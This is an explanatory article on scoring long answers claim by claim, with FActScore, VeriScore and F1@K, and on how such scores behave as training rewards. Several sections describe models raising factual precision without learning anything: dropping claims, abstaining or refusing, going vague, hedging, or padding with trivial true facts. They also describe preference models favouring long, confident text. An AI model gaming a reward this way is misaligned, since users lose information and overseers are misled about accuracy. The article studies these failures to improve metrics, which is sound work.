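# Trading Informativeness for Factual Precision When Language Models Are Rewarded Claim by Claim

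## How answers are scored claim by claim, and why saying less scores higher

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that often mixes true statements with false ones, called hallucinations. A grader can mark a one-word answer, such as the capital of a country, right or wrong. But a biography or an account of a disease contains dozens of statements, so a single mark gives little information about its accuracy. Graders therefore usually split a long answer into individual claims, check each one against a source such as Wikipedia or a web search, and report the share that passes.

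Developers have since made that share a training target, hoping that models will learn to be right more often. But the share also rises when a model leaves out whatever it is unsure of, answers in generalities or declines to answer, none of which helps the reader. How strongly training encourages this behavior depends on how the score works.

### Splitting, checking and dividing

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave the method its standard form in *FACTSCORE*. They asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human annotators broke every biography into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" yields three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. Other annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it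 supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the person. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

The score itself is a division. If an answer contains T atomic claims and the checker finds S of them supported, then

factual precision = S / T

and a model's FActScore is the average of this figure over the questions that it answers. One minus precision is the hallucination rate of a long answer, in the usage of Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The count S on its own, the answer's detail level, affects the score only through the ratio. Abstentions, where a model declines to answer or says that it does not know, drop out of the average altogether. The last row below shows what happens if they stay in and count as zero.

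| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score with abstentions as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 15.8 points on the official score, which leaves out questions a model refuses to answer. The lead falls to 7.7 points when refusals count as zero, so about half of it depends on how the metric treats them. Leaving refusals out is generous, though giving an honest "I don't know" a zero is harsh.

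Min and colleagues warned that a model may get a higher FActScore by abstaining too often or writing fewer facts, and they advised anyone who publishes a score to report the abstention rate and the number of claims with it. In their comparison of a dozen models, for example, the 13-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from early 2023, had very similar scores, although Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 claims and Alpaca's about 17.

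An answer can score highly even if it misses the point. One example is a short life of Mary I of England that is accurate claim by claim but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. FActScore gives every claim the same weight and doesn't penalize omissions, so neither a missing turning point nor a missing middle name lowers the score. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compares normal answers with adversarial ones in which the key information is missing or wrong, and FActScore is less sensitive to the difference than metrics that weight claims by their importance to the question.

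Human checking cost about $4 per biography, which is too expensive for training, where thousands of answers need a score. Min and colleagues built an automatic claim verifier instead. One language model splits the answer into claims, a search component fetches Wikipedia passages, and a second model uses the passages to judge each claim true or false. For each of the three systems, the best variant of the verifier came within two points of the human score. Changing the verifier affects the percentages far more than the rankings. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the pipeline with openly available models, and its scores for ten language models correlated with the original ones at over 0.99. But ChatGPT, which scored 71.6% and 60.4% under the two original automatic set-ups, scored only 46.5% under the rebuilt one.

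Training rewards each answer separately, so the verifier's errors no longer cancel out as they do over hundreds of biographies. Automation also weakened a safeguard against irrelevant claims. When humans did the scoring, these claims stayed in the denominator and lowered the score, but the automatic version has only two labels and cannot mark a claim as irrelevant. A true but off-topic claim will usually still fail if the verifier checks only the subject's own Wikipedia page, but it passes once the verifier searches the whole web, as the widely used successor VeriScore does.

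### The arithmetic of one more claim

Suppose that an answer already contains n claims, whose average probability of being true is P, and that the model could add one more with probability p. Assume for simplicity that the verifier makes no mistakes. Expected precision moves from P to (nP + p) / (n + 1), which is a change of

(p − P) / (n + 1).

Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's probability of being true, p, is higher than the answer's current expected score, P, and lowers it if p is lower. A claim that is 85% likely to be true therefore lowers the expected score of an answer currently at 90%, even though most readers would welcome the claim. This holds even if the claims are not independent, because the expected number of true claims is still the sum of their probabilities.

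If a model adds claims to an answer in order of confidence, starting with the surest, each new claim is at most as likely to be true as the average of those before it. Adding a claim therefore cannot raise the answer's expected precision, so an answer containing only the surest claim has the highest expected score.

For example, a model asked about a minor historical figure could offer ten claims with these probabilities of being true: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30.

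| Claims stated | Expected true claims | Expected false claims | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 5 | 4.61 | 0.39 | 92.2% |
| 10 | 7.11 | 2.89 | 71.1% |

In this example, omitting the last two claims raises precision more than learning the tenth fact. If training taught the model that fact perfectly, raising its probability from 0.30 to 1, the precision of the full answer would rise from 71.1% to 78.1%. Deleting the last two claims would raise it to 80.1% without the model learning anything.

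Not every deletion is a loss to the reader, however. Cutting the answer from ten claims to five removes 2.5 expected true claims and 2.5 expected errors. Many people would accept that trade, and would probably welcome it for medical or legal questions. Cutting from five claims to one removes 3.62 expected true claims to avoid 0.38 expected errors. Precision rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish the sensible cut from the bad one. Metrics such as F1@K address this by also giving credit for the number of supported claims, up to a target K.

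### From a score to a reward

A score becomes a reward when a training algorithm uses it to determine which answers a model should produce more often. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers that the verifier has already scored, while online training scores new answers as the model changes.

The best-known offline method is DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, with the largest updates on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. For factuality, a developer samples several answers per question, runs the verifier on each and marks the more precise one as preferred. In the ten-claim example,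 a five-claim answer scores 92.2 and a ten-claim answer scores 71.1, so DPO moves the model towards whatever distinguishes the shorter answer, including its brevity. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, took precautions against this. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so the study kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10% and whose precision differed by more than 10 points.

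Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, is a common algorithm for online training. The model writes a group of answers to one question, the reward function scores each of them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose four answers state the top one, five, eight and ten claims of the example. Their expected rewards are 0.990, 0.922, 0.801 and 0.711, with a mean of 0.856. After the mean is subtracted, the two short answers have scores of +0.134 and +0.066, and the two long ones −0.055 and −0.145. The model therefore writes shorter answers in the next round, even though the procedure does not measure length, and the comparison repeats with those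 answers. Slow scoring long hindered this kind of training. VeriScore needed about two minutes per answer until Chen and colleagues at Meta ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

Both methods restrain the model with a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the model that training started with. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) In its general form, training maximises

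expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where β sets the strength of the restraint. Rafailov and colleagues give the reasons for it: the model stays in the region where the reward is a reliable guide, its answers remain varied, and it does not collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. They also write down the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β).

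That formula gives an estimate of how well the penalty would limit the shift toward short answers. The reward gap between the one-claim and ten-claim answers in the example is 0.279. Suppose the starting model writes the short answer once for every hundred long ones. With β at 0.1, the trained model would write about 16 short answers for every hundred long ones. With β at 0.04, it would write the short answer more than ten times as often as the long one. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 and 0.003 for their factuality training, with a rule to stop if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. These settings do not map exactly onto the formula, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and real training ends well short of the ideal solution. They do suggest that the penalty mostly slows the shift toward short answers. The penalty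 also applies equally to any drift from the starting model, whether the model is learning facts or learning to leave them out.

### What happens as real answers grow

The derivation assumes that models put their surest claims first and that later claims are less reliable. Min and colleagues found this pattern in all three 2023 systems, with markedly lower precision in the later parts of a biography. They suggested that this was likely because early facts, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in the training text, and because an early mistake may lead to more.

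ChatGPT's precision was also lower for less familiar people, falling from 80% for the most familiar to 16% for the least. A system that answers equal numbers of questions at these two levels of precision averages 48%, but it can score 80% by declining the harder half.

Later studies disagreed about whether length itself harms accuracy. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, about the same 183 people and about 140 other subjects such as the Hendra virus, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. The paper's verifier checks each claim against a Wikipedia page, then searches Google for any claim that fails. On 786 claims that three people had also checked with full internet access, it agreed with the majority 89.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for FActScore,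 which rejects many true claims because it relies on a single Wikipedia page.

Precision on the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The theory predicts this decline, but the decline is small. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and the long biography contains the short one, then the additional 400 words were still about 89.5% accurate. Cutting a 500-word biography to 100 words would raise precision by 4 points but remove nearly four fifths of the true claims. Training that rewards only precision would still favor the shorter biography, so the small size of the effect doesn't protect the reader from losing those claims.

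Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations on the biographies. The first was that early errors cause later ones. They put false details in the opening sentence of each biography, which cut that sentence's precision from 97.1% to 83.0%, and let the model continue. The second sentence's precision fell by half a point, and the text after the opening was slightly more accurate than before (91.2% against 90.8%). Consistent with this, a statistical check on the order of errors showed that an unsupported claim made only the next claim more likely to be unsupported, and only slightly.

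The second candidate was the amount of preceding text. The model wrote a section of varying length on a person's early life or personal life, then a 200-word section on their career. The career section was about 92.3% to 92.8% accurate regardless of how much text came before it.

The remaining explanation was what they call facts exhaustion, in which the model runs out of facts it can state reliably about a topic and continues with details it is less likely to get right. To test this, they compared biographies of about 400 words on one topic with biographies that gave 200 words to each of two topics, with both sets covering the same material overall. Splitting the words between two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life.

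This evidence is indirect, since nobody can look inside GPT-4o and count the facts it has left, and the experiments cover only one model, which follows length instructions well. Still, of the three explanations, running out of facts is the one that matches the declining probabilities in the ten-claim example. If that explanation is correct, a model can't avoid the false claims at the end of a long answer just by paying more attention to its own earlier text. To write equally long answers without those errors, the model needs more stored information or a way to look things up.

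### Raising the score without knowing more

A model can improve its precision in several ways without learning anything new. The figures below show the effect of each on the full ten-claim answer, which starts at 71.1% precision.

- Omit: stating only the five surest claims gives 92.2%.
- Abstain: declining the question removes it from the average, which rises if the rest of the answers score above 71.1%.
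- Go vague: replacing the weakest claim, say an exact date, with "in the early twentieth century" at a probability of 0.95 gives 77.6%.
- Hedge: writing that the weakest claim "may" be true gives 75.7% if the verifier then skips it, and more if the verifier accepts it.
- Pad: adding ten filler claims, true at 0.99 each and of no use to the reader, gives 85.1%.

Padding defeats the obvious defence of counting claims. Under the marginal rule, an added claim lowers the score only if it is less certain than the current average, and trivial truths are more certain than almost anything. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on biographies made of facts that hold for nearly anyone, and tuned a second version on paraphrases of the same easy fact. Mistral's normal biographies scored 54.0% on FActScore, the trivial ones 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%.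 Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little knowledge of the people concerned, reached 82.2% after the same training on trivial facts. When Jiang and colleagues filtered out repeated and uninformative claims before the check, GPT-2's score dropped to 0.7%, while Mistral's normal biographies lost only about four points.

Researchers had taught these models to cheat. More worryingly, a model can also find such tricks during ordinary training for factuality. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five factuality methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* In some cases, outputs collapsed into refusals and one-word answers. One score rose because the metric left out refusals, and 36% of one method's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims.

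How a model raises its score seems to depend on the details of the training. At Meta, Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Averaged over six benchmarks, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9% and the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, much as expected from the arithmetic. The same step also taught the model to write out its reasoning before answering, so the selection of answers may not be the only cause. In an early online experiment, the model padded its answers instead. Asked who Leon Wildes is, it said that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then added a long run of correct facts about immigration law.

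Chen and colleagues' online run with precision as its only reward did not produce short answers either. The reward was precision with one added to the denominator, which slightly favours longer answers when precision is equal. Precision rose to 69.7%, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1. But GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the untrained model's only 43.5% of the time, which they attributed to added facts that were less relevant to the question.

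## Why raters and preference models favour long, confident answers

Most chatbots also go through training on human preferences, which pulls towards longer answers. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they like better. Developers train a preference model on many thousands of these choices, so that it can score new answers without a person. The usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score R such that

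probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A)).

An algorithm then trains the chatbot to produce answers with a high R, again with a KL penalty. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also prompt large language models to judge which of two answers is better, and report the results as a win rate.

Raters often have good reason to choose the longer answer. Someone who asks for a biography usually wants more than a nationality and a profession. Many readers would trade a little precision for the extra facts, and the loss of precision that Zhao and colleagues found in longer biographies was small.

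In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts for overall quality and another group check them for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, and far more than a factual error did. Longer texts also scored higher, up to the point where they became repetitive.

### How much of the gain is length

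Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained Llama-7B on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack Exchange), and synthetic conversations (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). The researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the preference model's scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, and the rest came from answers getting longer.

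They also replaced the preference model with a reward that measured only closeness to a target length. The model trained on this reward won 56% of comparisons against the pre-RLHF model on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Training on the real preference model gave 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves favour length.

Length alone wasn't enough to win, however. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens on WebGPT, against 118 for the model trained on length, but won only 48% of the time. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the trained model reached its target length by describing more. If so, part of the apparent length bias is a response to fuller content.

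The WebGPT raters favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of their labels. But among answers to the same question, scores from the preference model trained on those labels had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Optimization then magnifies the preference further. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55.7% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.23. With the KL setting of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the ideal solution described earlier multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23 / 0.04), or roughly 300. Real training stops far short of that, but the calculation shows how optimization can greatly amplify a slight preference among raters.

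Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference pairs by length to remove the bias towards long answers, with mixed results. On Stack Exchange, the resulting model wrote shorter answers than before RLHF (148 tokens against 203) and won 57% of comparisons with the standard RLHF model. On WebGPT, the balanced preference model agreed with human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, so it had apparently learned little from those labels besides length.

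Because the answers in these datasets differ in many ways at once, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, vagueness, jargon, list formatting or flattery. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four preference models and three commercial judges, including GPT-4o. The models chose the wordier version about 60% of the time. Averaged over all five features, exaggeration correlated at +0.36 with the preference models' choices but at −0.12 with people's, which suggests that people mildly disliked the features the models favoured.

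That corrects the simplest reading of the 2023 result, which is that preference models merely inherit a human preference for length. The averages are weak evidence about length by itself, though, because some rewrites added information as well as words. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol.

The finding on vagueness matters more for factuality training. When one answer made many broad statements and the other made a few specific ones, the preference models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Vaguer answers also have higher factual precision. A developer who adds a preference model to a precision reward to keep answers informative may therefore find that neither signal penalises vagueness.

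### Errors that raters miss in confident text

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, or no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carried out a more careful check on a subset of 300. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Texts with a factual error, according to the researchers |
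|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three groups in exactly the wrong order. They reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers found in assertive text, and more than one for every two in cautious text. The cautious texts contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that they were not neutral checkers, but that alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although this may be because good answers sound more assured.

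Raters seem to punish doubt more than they reward certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched an open preference model's training data for hedges, such as "I'm not certain, but maybe", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm sure". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Here too, the preference model showed a much stronger bias than its data. When it scored the opening words of replies about capital cities, plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

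In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer from a standard test set for preference models. The copies differed only in the confidence score attached to them, which was between 0 and 3 on one and between 7 and 10 on the other. The preference models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. Chatbots trained with RLHF also stated confidence near the top of the scale, while the same models had used more of the scale before RLHF.

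This bias can be at least partly removed. Leng and colleagues retrained a preference model to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then used it for RLHF. On a set of school mathematics problems, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank by 6.4 points, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

### When the less accurate model wins

Chen and colleagues at Meta compared two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with non-reasoning models from the same developers. They tested the models on six sets of factual questions, measured precision with VeriScore, and used GPT-4o to choose the preferred answer.

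| | QwQ-32B (reasoning) | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over counterpart | 68.0% | | 55.0% | |
| Factual precision | 38.3% | 51.4% | 44.7% | 55.0% |
| Supported claims per answer | 27.3 | 21.9 | 27.0 | 30.7 |

On the benchmark's hardest questions, from a set called Factory, GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers to Qwen2.5's 75.7% of the time, although the two models had almost the same number of supported claims, 8.8 for QwQ and 8.9 for Qwen2.5. Dividing these counts by precision suggests that QwQ made about 63 claims per answer and Qwen2.5 about 39, so nearly all of the extra claims were unsupported. Useful detail could explain GPT-4o's preference where QwQ supplied more true claims, but it doesn't explain the preference on Factory.

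DeepSeek-R1 won with fewer true claims than DeepSeek-V3, but it did not necessarily write less, because it could have made more false claims. On the biographies, the same division gives about 60 claims for each model. R1 had 19 supported claims and V3 had 24, yet GPT-4o preferred R1 60.3% of the time. The number of claims cannot explain that preference, so something else about R1's answers, perhaps their organisation, relevance or tone, must have appealed to the judge.

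These comparisons involve finished models that differ in many respects. Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tested the effect of rewarding a judge's preferences more directly, in a control run. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, with a language-model judge's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality as the reward. The share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, and in those of the smaller Qwen3-4B it rose from 66.2% to 68.1%. When they trained the 8B model with the paper's all-or-nothing accuracy reward instead, its share fell to 37.5%.

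The increase in false claims is modest, and errors on short questions fell slightly, from 60.6% to 58.4% for the larger model. But the training brought almost no measurable gain in appeal. The 8B model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges helpfulness, rose only from 54.7 to 55.0. In one worked example, correcting a factual mistake in an answer raised its rating by just 0.1, which suggests that a judge's score may give little protection against errors. A single example can't establish the average effect, but this one is consistent with the training results. Methods such as FLAME (2024) address the problem by giving accuracy its own training signal.

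### Unchecked facts, coverage and tone

Raters may favour long, confident answers because they cannot check the facts, because they value coverage, or because they take confidence as a sign of competence. Each reason calls for a different remedy.

Raters clearly favour these answers partly because facts are hard to check. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most of the errors, and they agreed with one another less about factual errors than about any other kind. Doctors should do better on medical questions. The largest body of evidence on experts comes from *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers from more than 700 clinicians. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, clinicians chose an answer they had rated less accurate only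 2.1% of the time. It seems that raters who notice an inaccuracy seldom prefer the answer that contains it.

That figure may make the clinicians look better than they are, since a person who likes an answer may also rate it as more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this in their attention checks, some of which paired a question with an answer to a different one. Crowdworkers rated these answers as less factual as well as less relevant, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

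The clinicians' votes also support the second explanation. In 39% of comparisons, the winning answer was no more accurate than the loser, so the clinicians must have preferred it for another reason. Winning answers were longer on average. Elhassan and colleagues measured how well different features predicted the votes, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588. All the features combined scored only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily. Answers that seemed more complete also tended to seem more accurate.

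Elhassan and colleagues call completeness a surface feature and treat its influence as a warning. For a patient, however, an answer that omits a drug interaction can be as dangerous as one that gets it wrong. Their data do support caution about length itself, since longer answers failed on accuracy 49.6% of the time and shorter ones 24.1%, although part of this gap may arise because harder cases call for longer answers.

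A taste for coverage does most damage when raters also fail to notice errors. Suppose that a rater gains one unit of satisfaction from every claim that seems true, loses one for every error noticed, and notices a share d of all errors. A claim with probability p of being true then changes the rater's satisfaction by an average of

1 − 2d(1 − p).

A rater who catches every error (d = 1) welcomes a claim only if it is more likely true than false. In the earlier ten-claim example, that rater would want the first seven claims and be indifferent to the eighth. A rater who catches fewer than half the errors welcomes every claim, however doubtful. Hosking's crowdworkers reported only about a fifth as many errors in normal text as the researchers did. Giving such raters a claim verifier could change their choices without changing what they value, but it would not justify a reward based on precision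 alone.

Tone alone affects preference models, as Leng's experiment with identical answers shows. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in people. They showed 25 participants trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The answer itself was not shown, so participants had only the wording to go on. About 90% relied on the answer after an emphatic opening, and nearly as many did after a plain one, but about 90% chose to look it up after a hedge.

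Relying on tone is sensible if the tone is accurate. In a further test, groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with feedback after each one. When correct answers were always worded confidently and wrong ones were always hedged, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and made the right decision only 86% of the time in the rounds where the wording matched the facts. A third group, which instead saw five hesitantly worded correct answers, recovered to 98%.

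## Measuring what an answer leaves out

Factual precision does not measure omissions. Factual recall measures them by calculating what share of the facts that should be in an answer actually appear there. This requires a list of those facts, and nobody can write a complete one for most open-ended questions. A short biography of Marie Curie should mention her Nobel Prizes, but whether it should name her doctoral supervisor depends on who is asking and how much they want to read. Most researchers therefore use a count of facts instead of a list.

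### A target instead of a list

Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models*, proposed choosing a number K of supported claims that a good answer should reach. Later papers such as *FactCorrector* (2026) use the same definition. For an answer with T claims, of which S are supported,

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

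F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two, and a single safe claim no longer earns a high score. An answer with no supported claims, such as a refusal, scores zero.

Until S reaches K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

Suppose the model could add one more claim, with probability p of being true. This would add 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the expected score rises if p is greater than S / (T + K), which is half the current F1@K. Under precision, p had to exceed the full current score. The results for the earlier ten-claim example, with K set at 10, are below.

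| Claims stated | Factual precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 61.5% |
| 8 | 80.1% | 71.2% |
| 9 | 75.7% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 71.1% | 71.1% |

The best answer now has nine claims instead of one, and including the ninth raises the score even though it has only a 40% chance of being true. Since F1@K can't exceed 1, the threshold for adding a claim can't exceed 50%. Below the target, every claim that is more likely true than false is worth adding, and so are some that are probably false.

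A reader who dislikes a false claim as much as they value a true one would want only claims that are at least 50% likely to be true. At a score of 70%, F1@K rewards adding claims that are more than 35% likely to be true, which treats a false claim as about half as bad as a true one is good. That might suit someone collecting leads to check later, but not a patient who minds an error four times as much as they value a correct statement and so should want only claims that are at least 80% likely to be true.

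Once an answer has K supported claims, recall stays at 1 and the score depends on precision alone. For an answer with 90% precision, the threshold for adding a claim then jumps from about 47% to about 90%. A claim that is 70% likely to be true therefore helps an answer that is one claim short of K but harms one that has reached K, even though the reader's interest in the claim is the same.

The choice of K therefore determines how much a model should say. In the example, the best answer has six claims if K is 5, nine if K is 10, and all ten if K is 20.

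### Where K comes from

K usually comes from VeriScore, the claim verifier behind many of the results described so far. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed it for answers that mix facts with advice, examples and opinion. FActScore and SAFE, the verifier from Wei and colleagues' paper, split everything in an answer into claims. In one case, SAFE extracted the remark that betacyanin, a plant pigment, is like a superhero cape. Nobody can check that remark, yet it would count against the model.

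VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state of affairs with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "he" with a name. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a second model reads up to ten search results and decides whether they support every part of the claim. In 360 comparisons, human annotators preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's only 26 times.

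An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. When annotators checked 320 claims against the search results, they found that 55% were supported, only 2.8% were contradicted, and the rest were inconclusive. Song and colleagues noticed that supported claims tended to read like an encyclopedia, while unsupported ones often asserted a connection that no search snippet mentioned, such as the effect of a general's leadership on a military exercise. A model trained on these labels could raise both its precision and recall by listing facts instead of explaining how they relate.

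For each type of question, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all 16 models they tested. K was 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations, 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long, detailed answers.

This makes the standard for a complete answer depend on which models are in the pool. If those models all write long answers, the target goes up. Song and colleagues warned that F1@K favours longer outputs and penalises models that answer concisely. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0% across six domains and the November version 43.5%. They attribute the gap to length, since the June version wrote about 16 sentences per answer and the November version about nine. Some users may well have preferred the shorter answers.

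The formula also has a mismatch, because K counts all extracted claims, including false ones, while S counts only supported claims. The target for correct content is therefore higher when the models in the pool hallucinate more. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, which removes the mismatch but guarantees that about half of the answers in the pool get full marks for recall.

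Other researchers simply choose a value for K. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, describe K as the number of supported facts a user wants, and use 64 for LongFact, twice VeriScore's figure. An answer with 40 claims, 32 of them supported, scores 88.9% with K at 32 and 61.5% with K at 64. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable unless K is the same. Amatya and colleagues found that even within one study, taking K from a different pool of models can shift the score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

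Chen and colleagues at Meta called K "semi-arbitrary" and reported the detail level directly, as a raw count of supported claims. VeriScore's published formula caps recall at 1, so their objection that recall can exceed 1 doesn't apply to it. Their stronger objection is that the typical length of model answers is a poor estimate of how many facts a question calls for. The raw count avoids this problem and lets readers apply their own standard. But it has no upper limit, so 40 supported claims always score higher than 30, even if the question needed only five. As a reward on its own, it would be worse than F1@K, because any claim with a chance of being true raises the expected count. It makes sense only alongside precision, which is how Chen and colleagues report it.

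### When someone supplies the facts

For some tasks, there is a complete list of what the answer should include. A company may want a customer-service reply that includes all of its updated guidelines for a faulty product and nothing else. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such cases. The model receives an instruction and a set of claims. In the full version of the task, it must write an answer that includes every claim and adds no others.

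This version of F1 doesn't require anyone to estimate how many facts belong in an answer, because K is the number of claims supplied with each question. Recall is the share of those claims that appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's claims that match a supplied one. Both still depend on a language model to extract and match claims correctly.

The benchmark also shows that a single K fits a whole domain poorly. VeriScore would apply the same K to all biographies, although those in two of the benchmark's sets required an average of 20.1 claims and those in a third required 50.5.

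He and colleagues tested a range of models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. None produced a perfect answer more than 30% of the time in the full version. The other answers left out a supplied claim, added a new one, or both. The models were given every fact they needed, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the omissions. Some of what is missing from ordinary answers may likewise be information that the model has but doesn't use.

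Training reduced the problem, raising Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 from 69.1% to 91.0%. He and colleagues started with an answer and its list of claims, removed some claims at random, and had a model write a second answer from the reduced list. The original answer fits the full list better, and the new one fits the reduced list better. Either can therefore serve as the preferred answer in DPO training, so an answer is not preferred merely for being shorter. To keep the model following instructions, He and colleagues chose between the two pairings based on how much the missing claims seemed to matter.

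The benchmark also has a partial version, for tasks such as summarising, where the model should select only the relevant claims. He and colleagues measure only precision on this version, since nobody has specified which claims belong in the summary. The same training raised precision from 73.6% to 93.3%. But a summary that restates only one supplied claim would score 100%, so the improvement does not show whether the summaries kept the important points.

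### Building a list from documents

An ordinary question comes with no list of relevant facts, but a researcher can try to compile one by searching. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes preset claim counts as coarse and potentially unreliable, and instead measures recall against the relevant facts in a collection of documents. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, take the same approach and weight each fact by importance.

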